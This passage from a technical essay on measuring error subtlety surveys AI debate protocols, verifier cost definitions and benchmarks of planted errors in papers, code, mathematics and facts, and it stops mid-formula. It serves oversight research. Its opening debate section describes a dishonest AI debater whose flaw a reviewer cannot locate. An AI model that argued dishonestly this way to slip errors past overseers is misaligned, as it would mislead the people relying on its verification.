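Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A dishonest debater could argue that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. A standard test proves that the number is not prime but doesn't show which of the two claims is false. To find out, the honest debater would have to factor the number, which is so hard that encryption relies on the difficulty. Once someone has a factor, a single division confirms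 it. Until then, a reviewer can correctly reject the argument but can't locate the error.

Experimenters can't easily plant flaws of this kind, because an answer key has to give the error's location. Detection rates for planted errors therefore mostly cover flaws that at least one person could locate.

Later work has tried to design debates that don't depend on finding the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) begins with an example where the usual method works. An AI reviewer claims that a function fails on a certain input, then disputes one library call in the trace, and then claims that the installed version of the library differs from its documentation. A human judge only has to check the version, but the method works only if the reviewer can find the faulty call.

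In prover-estimator debate, one AI (the prover) breaks a claim into sub-claims, and another (the estimator) assigns each a probability. The prover then has to show that one of the probabilities is wrong. If neither AI can locate the flaw, the prover loses the debate. But the prover can also lose when a true conclusion depends delicately on many uncertain sub-claims. In an earlier version of the proof that the method works, a key definition used conditional probabilities instead of marginal ones. This made the main theorem wrong until three of the researchers found and fixed the error.

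Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) showed in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that the success of spot checks depends on how easily a conclusion can be overturned. Suppose a conclusion counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it, but at most 49 do. If a dishonest debater lists 66 papers as supporting it, at least 17 of them do not. If the debater lists only 50, there may be just one that does not. A reviewer who checks ten listed papers at random has at least a 96% chance of finding a false listing in the first case, but may have only a 20% chance in the second.

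These two arguments rank in the opposite order by refutation length. The second has the shorter refutation because one wrong paper is enough to overturn its conclusion, while overturning the first takes 17. However, a reviewer who makes spot checks is less likely to find anything wrong with the second.

Li and colleagues measure this fragility using fractional block sensitivity, ρ. If the conclusion is false, a reviewer who samples the sub-claims in the best proportions has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one. ρ is about 4 for the list of 66 papers and 50 for the list of 50. If the reviewer has to break each chosen sub-claim down again, through d levels in total, the minimum chance falls to 1/ρᵈ, which is one in 64 when ρ is 4 and d is 3. They proved that no debate method can do substantially better without using more information about how people make their judgments.

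Their own method rejects arguments whose ρ is above an agreed limit. This suits conclusions that rest on many independent pieces of evidence, but mathematical proofs usually need every step to hold. A proof with 100 essential steps has a ρ of 100, so if one step is wrong, checking one step at random has a 1% chance of finding it.

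## What it costs a verifier to find the error

An error's refutation can be short but take a lot of work to find. To account for that work, an experimenter can run an automatic checking system and record how much money or computation it needs to find the error. This system, called the reference verifier, sets the scale. It could be a particular language model with a fixed prompt, a code interpreter and a search engine.

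The cost of an error e is the smallest budget c at which the reference verifier meets two conditions:

cost(e) = min{c : D(e, c) ≥ β and F(c) ≤ α}

D(e, c) is the chance that the verifier finds error e with budget c, and F(c) is its false-alarm rate on sound items with the same budget. The experimenter chooses β and α in advance, for example 80% and 5%. Since a language model can give different answers to the same question, the experimenter has to run it many times on each item to estimate D.

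A verifier's budget can be measured in dollars, tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) or model size. Dollars and tokens give a ratio scale, and a computer can repeat the measurement without a human panel.

### Why both rates have to be fixed

The false-alarm limit makes a big difference even for a verifier that doesn't reject everything. Nie and colleagues had gpt-5-mini judge each solution to a set of university competition problems 16 times, and rejected a solution if enough judgments were negative. The number of negative judgments required depended on the false-alarm limit.

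| False-alarm limit | Flawed solutions rejected |
|---|---|
| 0% | 28.5% |
| 5% | 58.1% |
| 10% | 75.4% |

Every row used the same solutions and computation. Rejecting a solution after a single negative judgment caused too many false alarms to meet even the 10% limit.

The price per warning doesn't account for how many warnings are correct, so an agent with cheaper warnings can cost more per correct warning. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) reports that the coding agent Codex cost $2.93 per security warning and Claude Code cost $1.77. If, for example, one in five of Codex's warnings and one in ten of Claude Code's were correct, each correct warning would cost $14.65 from Codex and $17.70 from Claude Code.

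The required detection rate can even change which of two errors is subtler. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on scientific discovery with AI, assumes that the share of invalid results a verifier accepts falls as a power of the computation spent. Applied to a single error, the formula is

miss rate = m(c/c₀)⁻ᵃ

where m is the miss rate at a starting budget c₀, and a measures how quickly extra spending helps. Reaching a detection rate β therefore costs c₀(m/(1 − β))^(1/a).

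Suppose c₀ is 10 cents and the false alarm rate stays at 5%. For error A, m is 60% and a is 0.5. For error B, m is 40% and a is 0.25. The resulting cost curves are illustrative.

| Required detection rate | Cost of error A | Cost of error B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $0.23 | $0.10 |
| 80% | $0.90 | $1.60 |
| 90% | $3.60 | $25.60 |

Error B takes less effort to find if a detection rate of 60% is enough, but seven times as much at 90%. An experimenter who reports only one effort figure per error should therefore state both rates next to it, and preferably give figures for several detection rates.

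### What extra computation buys

In practice, detection can level off below the required rate as a verifier uses more tokens. Nie and colleagues measured how detection changed with token use on the competition problems, this time with the model gpt-oss-120b and a false-alarm limit of 5%. With about 128,000 tokens per solution, repeated votes on whole solutions caught 41.4% of the flawed ones. OSVerify, their system for proposing errors and then checking them, caught 86.2%. A version with extra training for the checking step caught 94.8%, though the token count excludes that training.

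If the required detection rate is 80%, OSVerify can reach it with at most 128,000 tokens per solution. Voting may never reach it, because its detection rate levelled off as Nie and colleagues added votes. More votes give a better estimate of how often the model would reject a solution, but they don't help if the model usually misses the error. By this measure, the same set of errors could require a moderate number of tokens with one procedure and an infinite number with another.

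*Hard2Verify* also found that when the model gpt-oss-20b reasoned for longer, its score for judging individual steps rose from 59.7 to 70.9 out of 100. Taking a majority vote among as many as 16 short attempts barely changed the score. The score combines the share of flawed steps rejected with the share of sound steps accepted, so we can't use it to calculate how much computation a verifier needs to find an error at a fixed false-alarm rate.

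The same benchmark suggests that checking a step is easier than writing a correct one. If so, a reference verifier could be weaker, and therefore cheaper to run, than the model that wrote the solution. But there seems to be a limit to how weak it can be, because the weakest verifiers in the test accepted nearly every step. The published scores for Llama-3.3-70B imply that it rejected only about 10% of the flawed steps and 2% of the sound ones. Most of the errors would be too subtle for verifiers this weak to measure.

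### Saving expert reviews

In research mathematics, an expert's time is usually worth far more than a model's tokens. People spent more than 500 hours annotating the benchmark's 200 solutions, including several rounds of review, which averages more than two and a half hours per solution. Nie and colleagues therefore measure a verifier by how many flawed solutions it leaves for experts to read.

Suppose that a share p of the solutions is valid and that experts read everything the verifier passes. For each valid solution that reaches them, they read on average

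1 + (1 − p)(1 − β)/(p(1 − α))

solutions, where β is now the verifier's detection rate over the whole set of flawed solutions and α is its false-alarm rate. If 5% of solutions are valid and α is 5%, the formula simplifies to 1 + 20(1 − β). With gpt-oss-120b, voting rejected 38.4% of the flawed competition solutions, which means reading 13.3 solutions for every valid one. OSVerify rejected 70.4%, which reduces the number to 6.9. The trained version rejected 89.6%, which reduces it to 3.1.

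Across three sets of problems, OSVerify left experts with 46% fewer flawed solutions than voting, and its trained version left 57% fewer. In these comparisons, Nie and colleagues set the rejection thresholds on the same solutions they scored, so the false alarm rate on new solutions could exceed 5%.

These savings measure the value of a better verifier, not the subtlety of any single error. To measure an error's subtlety, an experimenter would need its detection rate at several budgets. A full accounting would also include the expert time wasted on appeals against false alarms.

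### Larger models and trained critics

In their 2024 experiments with CriticGPT, a model trained to write critiques of code, McAleese and colleagues also trained classifiers of different sizes to recognise whether someone had tampered with a program. Small classifiers struggled, and performance improved smoothly with size. This suggests using model size as another measure of a verifier's effort, and ranking planted bugs by the size of the smallest model that recognises them.

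Training in criticism can improve a verifier, as can making it larger. McAleese and colleagues estimated that an ordinary ChatGPT model would need about 30 times as much pre-training computation to catch as many inserted bugs as a CriticGPT model. Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. They made this estimate by simple extrapolation from smaller models and didn't build the larger one. Still, it suggests that finding the same bugs would take much more computation if the reference verifier lacked training in criticism.

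A bug could also rank among the subtlest for a classifier but be fairly ordinary for a critic. McAleese and colleagues found that critics caught the inserted bug in about 54% of the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong. The comparison did not match the classifier and the critics on false-alarm rate, though, and a critique with several comments has more chances to mention the bug.

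The effort a verifier needs to find an error can also depend on how much computation went into producing it. For a test using pairs of competition programs, McAleese and colleagues sampled many answers to find wrong solutions that people struggled to recognise. A single critique from a model didn't help people much. They suspected this was because they had used far more computation to find the solutions than to criticise them, but they did not test whether more critiques would have helped.

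More recent tests report costs in dollars. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 caught 71.9% of real bugs within its top five findings, at a cost of $2.97. It caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had noticed before the code was merged, and 64.2% of those that people noticed only afterwards. The bugs that reviewers missed were therefore somewhat harder for the model too, but it still found most of them, so a bug that is hard for people to find isn't necessarily hard for a model.

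The choice of procedure also matters a lot for code. *PROBE* (2026), which compares the bugs that coding agents find with those that maintainers fix, tested several ways of searching 20 software repositories. A single simple prompt found less than 1% of the known bugs. Hound, an existing security agent, found less than half as many bugs as the system built for the study, at 8.6 times the cost. The same bugs would therefore look much subtler if the reference verifier were Hound rather than the study's own system.

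### Effort judged and effort spent

For factual text, an experimenter can ask people how much effort a check would take, or record what a checker spends. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VEX-Bench*, did both for 5,880 attempts to make language models write misleading news articles. Their scale for verification effort has five grades:

1. A reader can debunk the article in under a minute.
2. The check takes a few public sources.
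3. It takes hours of research or specialist reading.
4. It takes an expert or restricted data.
5. Several claims need an expert, and some may be impossible to verify.

Two people rated 100 of the articles from the text alone. An AI judge, adjusted to match their ratings, rated the whole collection. These ratings are estimates of effort on an ordinal scale.

The researchers measured spending by giving the articles to an AI agent that could search the web. Checking an article cost 17.9 cents on average, while writing one cost 1.4 cents. Searches made up 64% of the checking cost. Each search cost 2.5 cents, so the agent made between four and five per article on average.

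Checking an article cost between 3.6 and 169 times as much as writing it, depending on the model that wrote it. Most of this range comes from the cost of writing, which varied from 0.13 to 4.34 cents, while the cost of checking varied only from 15.5 to 21.6 cents. The article with the highest ratio was therefore not much harder to check than the others.

The prompting methods also ranked differently by effort rating than by checking cost. The method with the highest effort ratings, 79 out of 100 for invented stories and 68 for rewritten ones, produced articles that cost 17.4 cents to check, slightly less than average. The articles that cost the most to check, at 23 cents, came from a method with ratings of only 55 and 47.

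One likely reason is that the agent could search only public websites. Articles with higher effort ratings tended to contain more claims for which it found insufficient evidence. An agent that gives up after five searches has spent little, even if the claim would take an expert a week to settle. An error that a verifier can't find with any budget has infinite cost by the definition above, but a record of spending might list it at 17 cents. The *VEX-Bench* figures therefore give the average cost of checking an article, not the cost of reaching a stated detection rate.

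### Comparing costs across tasks

Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, come closer to the definition. Their system sends each answer to one of two small models and uses a stronger checker when the small model's result is uncertain. They required the system to accept at most 20% of wrong answers and reject at most 20% of right ones. The costs below are averages per answer, where 1 is the cost of using the stronger checker.

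| Task | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 0.308 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.366 |
| Trivia | 0.278 |
| Pairs of linear equations | 0.263 |

The stronger checker was GPT-4o for the competition mathematics and trivia, and a simple program with access to the correct answers for the logic puzzles and equations. Hajihashemi and Shen assigned both checkers the same cost. If they had used the program's real running cost, the measured cost of finding errors in the logic puzzles and equations would probably have been much lower. The table therefore probably overstates the subtlety of errors in logic puzzles, which appear to be the subtlest.

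A low cost is not very informative when the verifier misses most of the errors, so costs have to be compared at matching error rates. When one small model was used throughout, the cheaper model cost more in total than the more expensive one on competition mathematics (0.371 against 0.343), because it consulted the stronger checker more often. On trivia, it cost less (0.293 against 0.345). But all four runs accepted more than 20% of the wrong answers, and in mathematics the cheaper model accepted 77%.

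### The tool that exposes each error

Each of the three running examples becomes cheap to find with a suitable tool.

| Error | Tool | What the verifier does |
|---|---|---|
| Booking error | Code interpreter | Tests the function on back-to-back bookings in both orders |
| Lost root | Computer algebra system | Solves the equation and compares the roots with the answer |
| Curie date | Search engine | Looks up the year of the prize |

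Running the code or solving the equation takes almost no effort, so most of the verifier's effort goes into reading the item and deciding what to test. The booking function gives different answers when back-to-back bookings are swapped, so the verifier can expose the fault without knowing the right answer.

The wrong Curie date could be the most expensive of the three errors to find. A verifier that looks up the biography's 15 claims in random order needs eight searches on average to reach it, which costs 20 cents at 2.5 cents per search. But one search result could cover several claims, and a model that has memorized the date needs no search.

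The experimenter's choice of tools can determine which domain's errors look subtle. A verifier with a code interpreter but no search engine finds the booking error easily and may never find an obscure wrong date. Giving every verifier all three tools avoids this bias, but some tools still take more resources to use than others.

### How the measure drifts

Measured costs go out of date when prices change, and because prices don't fall together, the ratios between costs change too. Suppose that tokens become 90% cheaper while searches still cost 2.5 cents each. The average factual check in *VEX-Bench* would fall from 17.9 to 12.1 cents. A mathematical check that also cost 17.9 cents, all for tokens, would fall to 1.8 cents. By this measure, the factual error would become nearly seven times as subtle as the mathematical one, although neither error had changed.

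Counting tokens instead of dollars removes the effect of price changes, but it leaves out searches and treats tokens from all models as equal. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested code reviewers whose prices for the same amount of input differed by a factor of 15.

New tools cause a more serious kind of drift because they help with some errors much more than others. For example, a proof may use a lemma as if it were stronger than it is, and a reader may not notice if the two passages are far apart. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a method that rewrites a proof as self-contained blocks, so that a verifier can compare the lemma with its use without rereading the whole solution. The amount of text in each check did not grow with the length of the proof. Such a tool could make this kind of error much easier to find but do little for a mistake in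 arithmetic. In code review, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that giving the reviewer access to the whole repository worked much better than showing only the changed lines.

How hard it is to find a factual error can also change when a model learns new facts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught language models invented facts and then retrained them with different answers. The retrained models gave the new answer to open questions, but when asked to verify a statement, they often accepted both the old answer and the new one. A verifier without a search engine could therefore miss an outdated fact even after learning the correct one.

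A model may also have seen a published error and its correction during training. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* tested for this effect by comparing detection rates for security flaws that developers fixed before and after each of three training cutoffs. With the mix of projects and flaws held constant, the detection rate for the later fixes was 2.6 percentage points higher in one comparison, and 7.3 and 6.5 points lower in the others. All three differences could be due to chance, but the test was too small to rule out a substantial effect.

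### Freezing the reference verifier

The usual response to these problems is to keep the reference verifier unchanged and report its model version, prompt, tools, budget and date, along with the prices used. Experimenters could then measure new errors on the same scale as old ones. A model with downloadable weights is safer for this than an online service, which the provider may change or withdraw. Experimenters also need to freeze the search engine, for example by replacing it with a dated copy of an encyclopaedia.

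A frozen verifier makes the measurements repeatable, but it gradually becomes less useful for predicting how current reviewers will perform. An error that cost $5 to find with an old model might cost one cent with a new one. Experimenters could keep a set of old errors and measure them again whenever they adopt a new verifier. If every cost falls by about the same factor, they can convert the old scale to the new one.

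If some costs fall far more than others, no single conversion factor will work, and experimenters will have to publish separate costs for each verifier. Such uneven falls may be common, since even the relative cost of two checking methods can depend on the model. *VeriHarness* (2026) compared its own method for choosing the best of several attempts at a task with an existing one called LLM-as-a-Verifier. The new method cost a tenth as much as the existing one with Gemini 3.5 Flash, but about half as much with Claude Opus 4.8.

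Freezing the verifier can't ensure that it needs the same effort as a person to find an error. To predict what people will miss, experimenters have to test a human panel on some of the same errors and check whether the errors that take the verifier more effort are also harder for people to find.

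## Studies that put several kinds of error before the same reviewers

If errors in mathematics and errors of fact can be ranked together by subtlety, different reviewers should agree on which kind is harder to find. Experimenters can test this by planting several kinds of error and giving them all to the same reviewers.

### Four types of error in 30 papers

Zubeldia and colleagues ran such a test on 15 preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, posted after the reviewing models' training data ended. They kept one copy of each paper clean and had a language model plant four errors in each of three other copies: one in a claim about a cited source, one in a number, one in the mathematics, and one "general issue", such as a typo or a contradiction between sections. Each type appeared once at each of three levels, for twelve errors per paper. One paper had too few equations for its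 three mathematical errors, so the total is 357.

The table gives an example of each level for two of the types.

| Level | Numerical error | Citation error |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle | The abstract gives a range of 0.29–0.35, but the upper end in the body is 0.34 | A cited result of 14.3% becomes 16.5% |
| Clear | A 200-fold speedup supposedly cuts 13 hours to 6 minutes (it should be 4) | A result for some forms of dark matter annihilation becomes a result for all of them |
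| Blatant | The abstract mentions 140 dwarf galaxies, but the body lists 14 | An upper limit on the energy of cosmic rays becomes a lower limit |

All three numerical errors are one-character edits, so edit distance would rate them as equally subtle.

Twelve AI systems reviewed the papers. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each run with two prompts, a one-sentence request for a referee report and 978 lines of instructions. Claude Code, which could run programs and fetch papers, received the same two prompts. The researchers' own system, Skepthical, is required to retrieve cited papers and check equations and numbers with software. The other three were publicly available reviewers, two of them small models that found almost nothing.

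Three AI judges voted on whether each review had identified each planted error. For one paper, a researcher rechecked 132 of these decisions without seeing the votes and agreed with the judges on 127. In the other five, the judges had decided that the review identified the error and the researcher disagreed, so the published detection rates may be slightly too high.

### Blatant errors that are harder to find than subtle ones

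The next table shows average detection rates, leaving out the two small models.

| Type | Papers | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | Astrophysics | 9% | 13% | 24% |
| Citations | Machine learning | 22% | 31% | 52% |
| Numbers | Astrophysics | 54% | 59% | 72% |
| Numbers | Machine learning | 57% | 70% | 71% |
| Mathematics | Astrophysics | 47% | 40% | 59% |
| Mathematics | Machine learning | 55% | 59% | 64% |
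| General issues | Astrophysics | 54% | 41% | 69% |
| General issues | Machine learning | 71% | 45% | 81% |

In astrophysics, the reviewers caught 24% of the blatant citation errors but 54% of the subtle numerical ones. Zubeldia and colleagues calibrated the subtlety levels only within each error type, so two sets of errors with the same label can differ in detection rate by a factor of three or more.

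Even among general issues, the reviewers caught fewer of the clear errors than of the subtle ones in both fields. The subtle errors included "affect" for "effect", while the clear ones included a mention of preliminary checks that appear nowhere else in the paper. A typo does less harm than invented evidence but is easier to spot, so this part of the scale seems to rank severity rather than subtlety.

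The evidence for a steady rise is strongest for citations, where the rise was statistically significant in both fields. For numbers and mathematics, it was significant only in machine learning.

### Whether reviewers agree on the hardest type

Ten systems found a reasonable number of errors in astrophysics, and nine did in machine learning, where the researchers did not run one of the public reviewers. In 18 of these 19 cases, the system found a smaller share of the citation errors than of any other type. The exception was Gemini with the one-sentence request in astrophysics, which found two of 45 citation errors and one of 42 mathematical errors.

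The confidence intervals support this ranking well in astrophysics. GPT-5.5 with the long instructions, for example, caught 18% (±9 points) of the citation errors and 73% (±11 points) of the next-hardest type. The gap is less certain in machine learning, where Claude Code with the long instructions caught 60% (±12 points) of citation errors and 71% (±16 points) of mathematical ones.

There is much less agreement about the other three types. Numerical errors were the easiest, alone or tied, in 12 of the 19 cases, general issues in six, and mathematics in one. Some of these differences could easily be chance. In astrophysics, for example, Skepthical caught 82% of the general issues and 80% of the numerical errors, and the intervals overlap almost completely.

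Changing the instructions produced much clearer reversals. Zubeldia and colleagues also tried a 471-word prompt that lists the four kinds of error with brief examples. The table compares its results with those of the one-sentence request in the three clearest cases.

| Reviewer and papers | One sentence: mathematics | One sentence: general issues | List of errors: mathematics | List of errors: general issues |
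|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, astrophysics | 19% | 44% | 71% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, astrophysics | 2% | 27% | 41% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, machine learning | 40% | 67% | 86% | 61% |

Mathematical errors look subtler than general issues with the one-sentence request but more obvious with the list, though the model and the papers are the same. A rough calculation that treats the errors as independent puts each of the six gaps at more than 2.5 standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain them. The order flipped between prompts in six of the eight combinations of reviewer and field. In the other two, the reviewer was GPT-5.5, which did better on mathematics with either prompt.

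Some of the improvement in mathematics may come from reviewers objecting more readily. In astrophysics, the list led to many more false complaints, mostly about mathematics. We can't correct for this with d′, because the study's "false-positive rate" is the share of complaints about clean copies that were wrong, rather than the share of clean copies that drew a false complaint. By the study's measure, 30% of the mathematical complaints in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning were wrong, compared with 3% of the complaints about general issues.

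### Retrieval, code and knowledge of the field

Citation errors are the errors in this benchmark most like the wrong Curie date, because a reviewer has to know the source or look it up. Skepthical, which reads the cited papers, caught 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, and no other system caught more than 27%. Claude Code could also have fetched the papers but, according to its logs, never did.

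In machine learning, the advantage disappeared. Skepthical caught 53%, while Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Code, given the long instructions, caught 58–60% without opening any cited papers. The models seem to know this literature well enough to recognise many false claims about it.

Another possible explanation is that the planted errors in machine learning were easier. Zubeldia and colleagues had an AI model sort the citation errors by whether a reader who knows the field could reject them without opening the source. The model judged that such a reader could reject 14 of the 45 errors in machine learning and four of the 45 in astrophysics. The three language models with long instructions together caught 47% of the citation errors in machine learning and 17% in astrophysics. If the machine learning errors had had the same mix as those in astrophysics, the machine learning figure would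 have been 40%, so the mix explains about a quarter of the difference. The rest remains when errors from the same group are compared across the two fields. The sorting is only approximate, because one model did it in a single pass.

Running code helped in astrophysics. With the long instructions, Claude Code's detection rate was 12 percentage points higher for numerical errors and 16 points higher for mathematical errors than the same model's rate in a single call without tools. In machine learning, where the papers had fewer equations, neither difference was significant.

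Tools made no such difference when the agent received only the one-sentence request. In astrophysics, it read the paper and replied without writing any scripts. It found fewer errors than the single call did in both fields. Experimenters should therefore record which tools a reviewer used as well as which were available.

### Whether reviewers catch the same errors

Two reviewers can both find citation errors hard to catch and still catch different ones. For the astrophysics papers, Zubeldia and colleagues calculated correlations between the errors that different reviewers caught. A correlation of 1 means that two reviewers caught exactly the same errors, and 0 means that they overlapped only as much as expected by chance, given their detection rates. The correlations ranged from about 0.2 to 0.54.

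Across all errors, the correlation between what Skepthical caught and what Claude Code with the long instructions caught was 0.27. It was about 0.04 among numerical errors alone, and also among citation errors alone. The two systems caught 80% and 91% of the numerical errors, so they would agree on about 75% of them by chance, and they agreed hardly more often than that. Ranking individual numerical errors by one system's results would barely help predict which ones the other will miss.

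Luck may account for part of the disagreement, because each system reviewed each copy only once. If a reviewer has an even chance of catching an error, two runs of the same reviewer will disagree about it half the time. The study would need repeated reviews to separate this variation from lasting differences between systems.

Results were somewhat more consistent for whole papers than for individual errors. Across the ten stronger systems, the share of errors caught in each paper had a mean correlation of 0.39, so the systems had some tendency to miss more errors in the same papers.

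The benchmark has no errors in programs, so it can't show where an error like the booking error would rank. Its strength is that, within each field, the same kind of model planted all the errors under the same rules, and every reviewer received the same copies.

### How construction affects detection rates in *FindTheFlaws*

*FindTheFlaws* includes programs, mathematics, science, medicine, law and the constructed language Lojban, but Recchia and colleagues obtained the flawed items in different ways.

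For mathematics and related subjects, GPT-4 planted an error in each expert-written solution. The researchers checked and revised the results by hand and kept 95. For science, the model drafted the flawed solutions, and specialists then changed 165 of the 198 drafts, making them more likely to fool a non-expert where possible. The programming errors were selected because an early GPT-4 had missed them.

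The medical errors are a model's own mistakes on exam questions, not planted ones. The researchers selected the answers so that 80% were wrong. The table shows how two later models did on the four collections.

| Collection | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: flawed rejected | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: sound rejected | GPT-4o: flawed rejected | GPT-4o: sound rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and related subjects | 95% | 32% | 82% | 29% |
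| Science | 92% | 42% | 75% | 34% |
| Programming | 93% | 19% | 58% | 18% |
| Medical exam questions | 79% | 5% | 48% | 2% |

All five models that Recchia and colleagues tested detected the medical errors least often, which makes those errors look the subtlest, but the models also rejected very few sound medical answers. Claude's d′, which takes both rates into account, is about 2.5 in medicine and between 1.6 and 2.4 in the other three collections. By that measure, the medical errors would be the easiest to tell apart from sound work.

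How the set was built could explain both results. The sound medical answers are the ones the original model got right, so they probably belong to easier questions than the wrong ones. A reviewer with knowledge similar to that model's would tend to accept both the right and the wrong answers. In mathematics and science, each problem comes with a sound solution and a flawed one, so the two groups of solutions belong to equally difficult problems.

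Selection may also have affected the programming results. GPT-4o caught fewer of these bugs than any of the other four models, and it might share some weaknesses with the older model that missed them, which comes from the same company. However, GPT-4o also caught the fewest errors in mathematics, where the researchers made no such selection.

The collection contains a second set of medical errors, which shows how much the way a set is built can matter within one domain. The researchers had models write arguments about surgery, and two doctors reviewed every sentence. The researchers labelled a sentence as flawed only if both doctors objected to it, which gave 598 flawed sentences. They left out another 479 that only one doctor objected to, and some of those may have contained the subtlest errors.

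On a sample of 39 flawed sentences, the majority vote of three other clinicians was right 90% of the time. On the exam questions, a single clinician recognised only 44% of the flawed answers. The two figures don't measure the same skill, because three votes are better than one and a sentence is easier to check than a whole answer. But both come from doctors reviewing medical text, and they differ widely. The gap between the programmers' detection rate of 98% and the clinician's 44% therefore can't show that programmers are better reviewers than doctors, or that bugs are more obvious than medical errors.

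Comparisons between models on the same collection are safer, as long as the selection doesn't favour one of them. To compare domains, experimenters would at least have to use the same construction method in each.

### People checking arithmetic, logic and facts

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, used one procedure to plant errors in AI-written solutions to school arithmetic problems, logic puzzles and factual questions that take several sources to answer. The 50 participants, recruited in university classes, each checked solutions to only one of the three kinds of problem.

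The solutions came in six formats, including an ordinary step-by-step argument, one that divided the problem into smaller ones, and one that applied a general template. The researchers planted exactly one wrong calculation or false premise in each flawed solution and checked it by hand.

Adding up the published counts for all formats gives the following results:

| Result | Reviews | Share |
|---|---|---|
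| Flawed solution flagged | 163 of 173 | 94% |
| Correct step identified | 109 of 173 | 63% |
| Correct step and type of error identified | 43 of 173 | 25% |
| Sound solution flagged | 32 of 227 | 14% |

In ten of the 163 reviews, the participant answered "I cannot determine" when asked for the faulty step, but still counted as having flagged the solution.

Most of the errors were evidently easy to notice. The solutions had only about four steps, and the researchers kept only the 27 of 140 problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in all six formats. Detection was so close to 100% that a real difference between arithmetic and factual errors could be hard to see.

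Localisation left more room for differences than detection did, but it depended heavily on the format. Overall detection was similar in the step-by-step and template formats, at 92% and 96%. Among participants who chose a particular step in a flawed solution, 21 of 22 chose the right one in the step-by-step format, but only 12 of 23 did in the template format. Programs, proofs and biographies are also laid out very differently, so a gap in localisation between them could partly reflect layout.

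Lim and colleagues avoid some comparisons between the three kinds of problem because the design doesn't support them. They planted arithmetic and logic errors in all six formats but factual errors in only two, the template and the division into smaller problems, because in the other four they couldn't cleanly change a fact without altering the sources shown to participants. If participants located fewer factual errors, the format might be responsible.

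A fairer comparison would use only the two formats that all three kinds share. That would leave six flawed solutions of each kind, based on three problems, which is too few to say much about arithmetic or facts in general. The factual questions also came with about 156 words of text, compared with 40 for arithmetic. The published detection results are broken down only by format, so they don't show which kind of problem was hardest.

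### Mistakes planted in AI papers

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) tested only one AI reviewer, their GPT-5-based checker, so the study can compare types of error but not reviewers. They planted 90 mistakes in copies of five AI papers that team members had co-written, with six mistakes per copy. The checker reviewed each copy three times.

| Where the mistake was | Detection rate |
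|---|---|
| Mathematics or formula | 66.7% |
| Table or figure | 61.9% |
| Text | 55.9% |
| Cross-reference | 53.8% |
| All | 60.0% |

Bianchi and colleagues conclude that the checker handles structured mathematics better than prose, but the differences are too small to support that conclusion in a test of this size. Even if the mistakes had been divided evenly, each category would have had about 22, and a detection rate near 60% would have a 95% interval of roughly 20 points either way. Reviewing each copy three times reduces the effect of random variation in the checker's answers, but it doesn't increase the number of mistakes tested.

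The categories also sort mistakes by where they appear rather than by what a reviewer needs to know to find them. A wrong total in a table counts as a table mistake, whereas Zubeldia and colleagues would call it numerical. Some of the planted mistakes were miscalculations that needed no special knowledge to find, while others required advanced mathematics. If more of the easy ones were in formulas than in text, that could produce the same ranking even if a mistake's location had no effect on how easy it was to find.

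The researchers measured false alarms on a separate set of 60 published papers. Human experts confirmed 263 of the checker's 316 complaints, so about 17% were false. As in Zubeldia and colleagues' study, this figure is a share of complaints, so it can't be combined with the detection rates to calculate d′.

### The same errors on two measures

Within a single domain, di Biase and colleagues measured both the share of reviewers who found defects and their search times, and Mittal and Arike compared edit size with the share of errors caught. None of the four studies with several kinds of error reports more than one of the five measures for the same errors.

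Zubeldia and colleagues report each system's cost, from about $0.33 to $2.41 per review. But each review covered all four error types at once, so the cost of finding a citation error can't be separated from the cost of finding a numerical one. They have published the planted errors, though, so other researchers could calculate edit distances and compare them with the detection rates.

Lim and colleagues' website logged participants' answers and the time they spent on each item, and the team plans to release both. If the logs separate the time spent searching for an error from the time spent on follow-up questions, they could show whether errors that fewer people locate also take longer to find, and whether this holds for arithmetic, logical and factual errors.

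## Whether one scale can cover code, mathematics and facts

With a single scale of subtlety, an experimenter could match a set of bugs with a set of wrong dates. If a reviewer then caught 80% of the bugs and 50% of the dates, the gap would be due to the reviewer and not to the choice of errors. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. Competent reviewers rank errors in the same order of subtlety.
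2. The order survives a change of tools or time limit.
3. Something links the domains, such as reviewers who work in all of them, items that belong to more than one, or a unit that means the same in each.
4. The experimenter fixes the scale independently of the detection rates under comparison.

### The case for human minutes

Search time is the best candidate for a common scale because it is a ratio scale and experimenters can time experts in any domain. METR has already built a time-based scale for the tasks that AI systems perform.

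*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) places factual tasks and bug fixes on the same scale, the time people take to complete them. It defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take over tasks that the model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues timed professionals on most of their 170 tasks, which take people from a second to many hours. Looking up simple facts on Wikipedia takes about a minute, and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine.

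They fitted the following formula to each model's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

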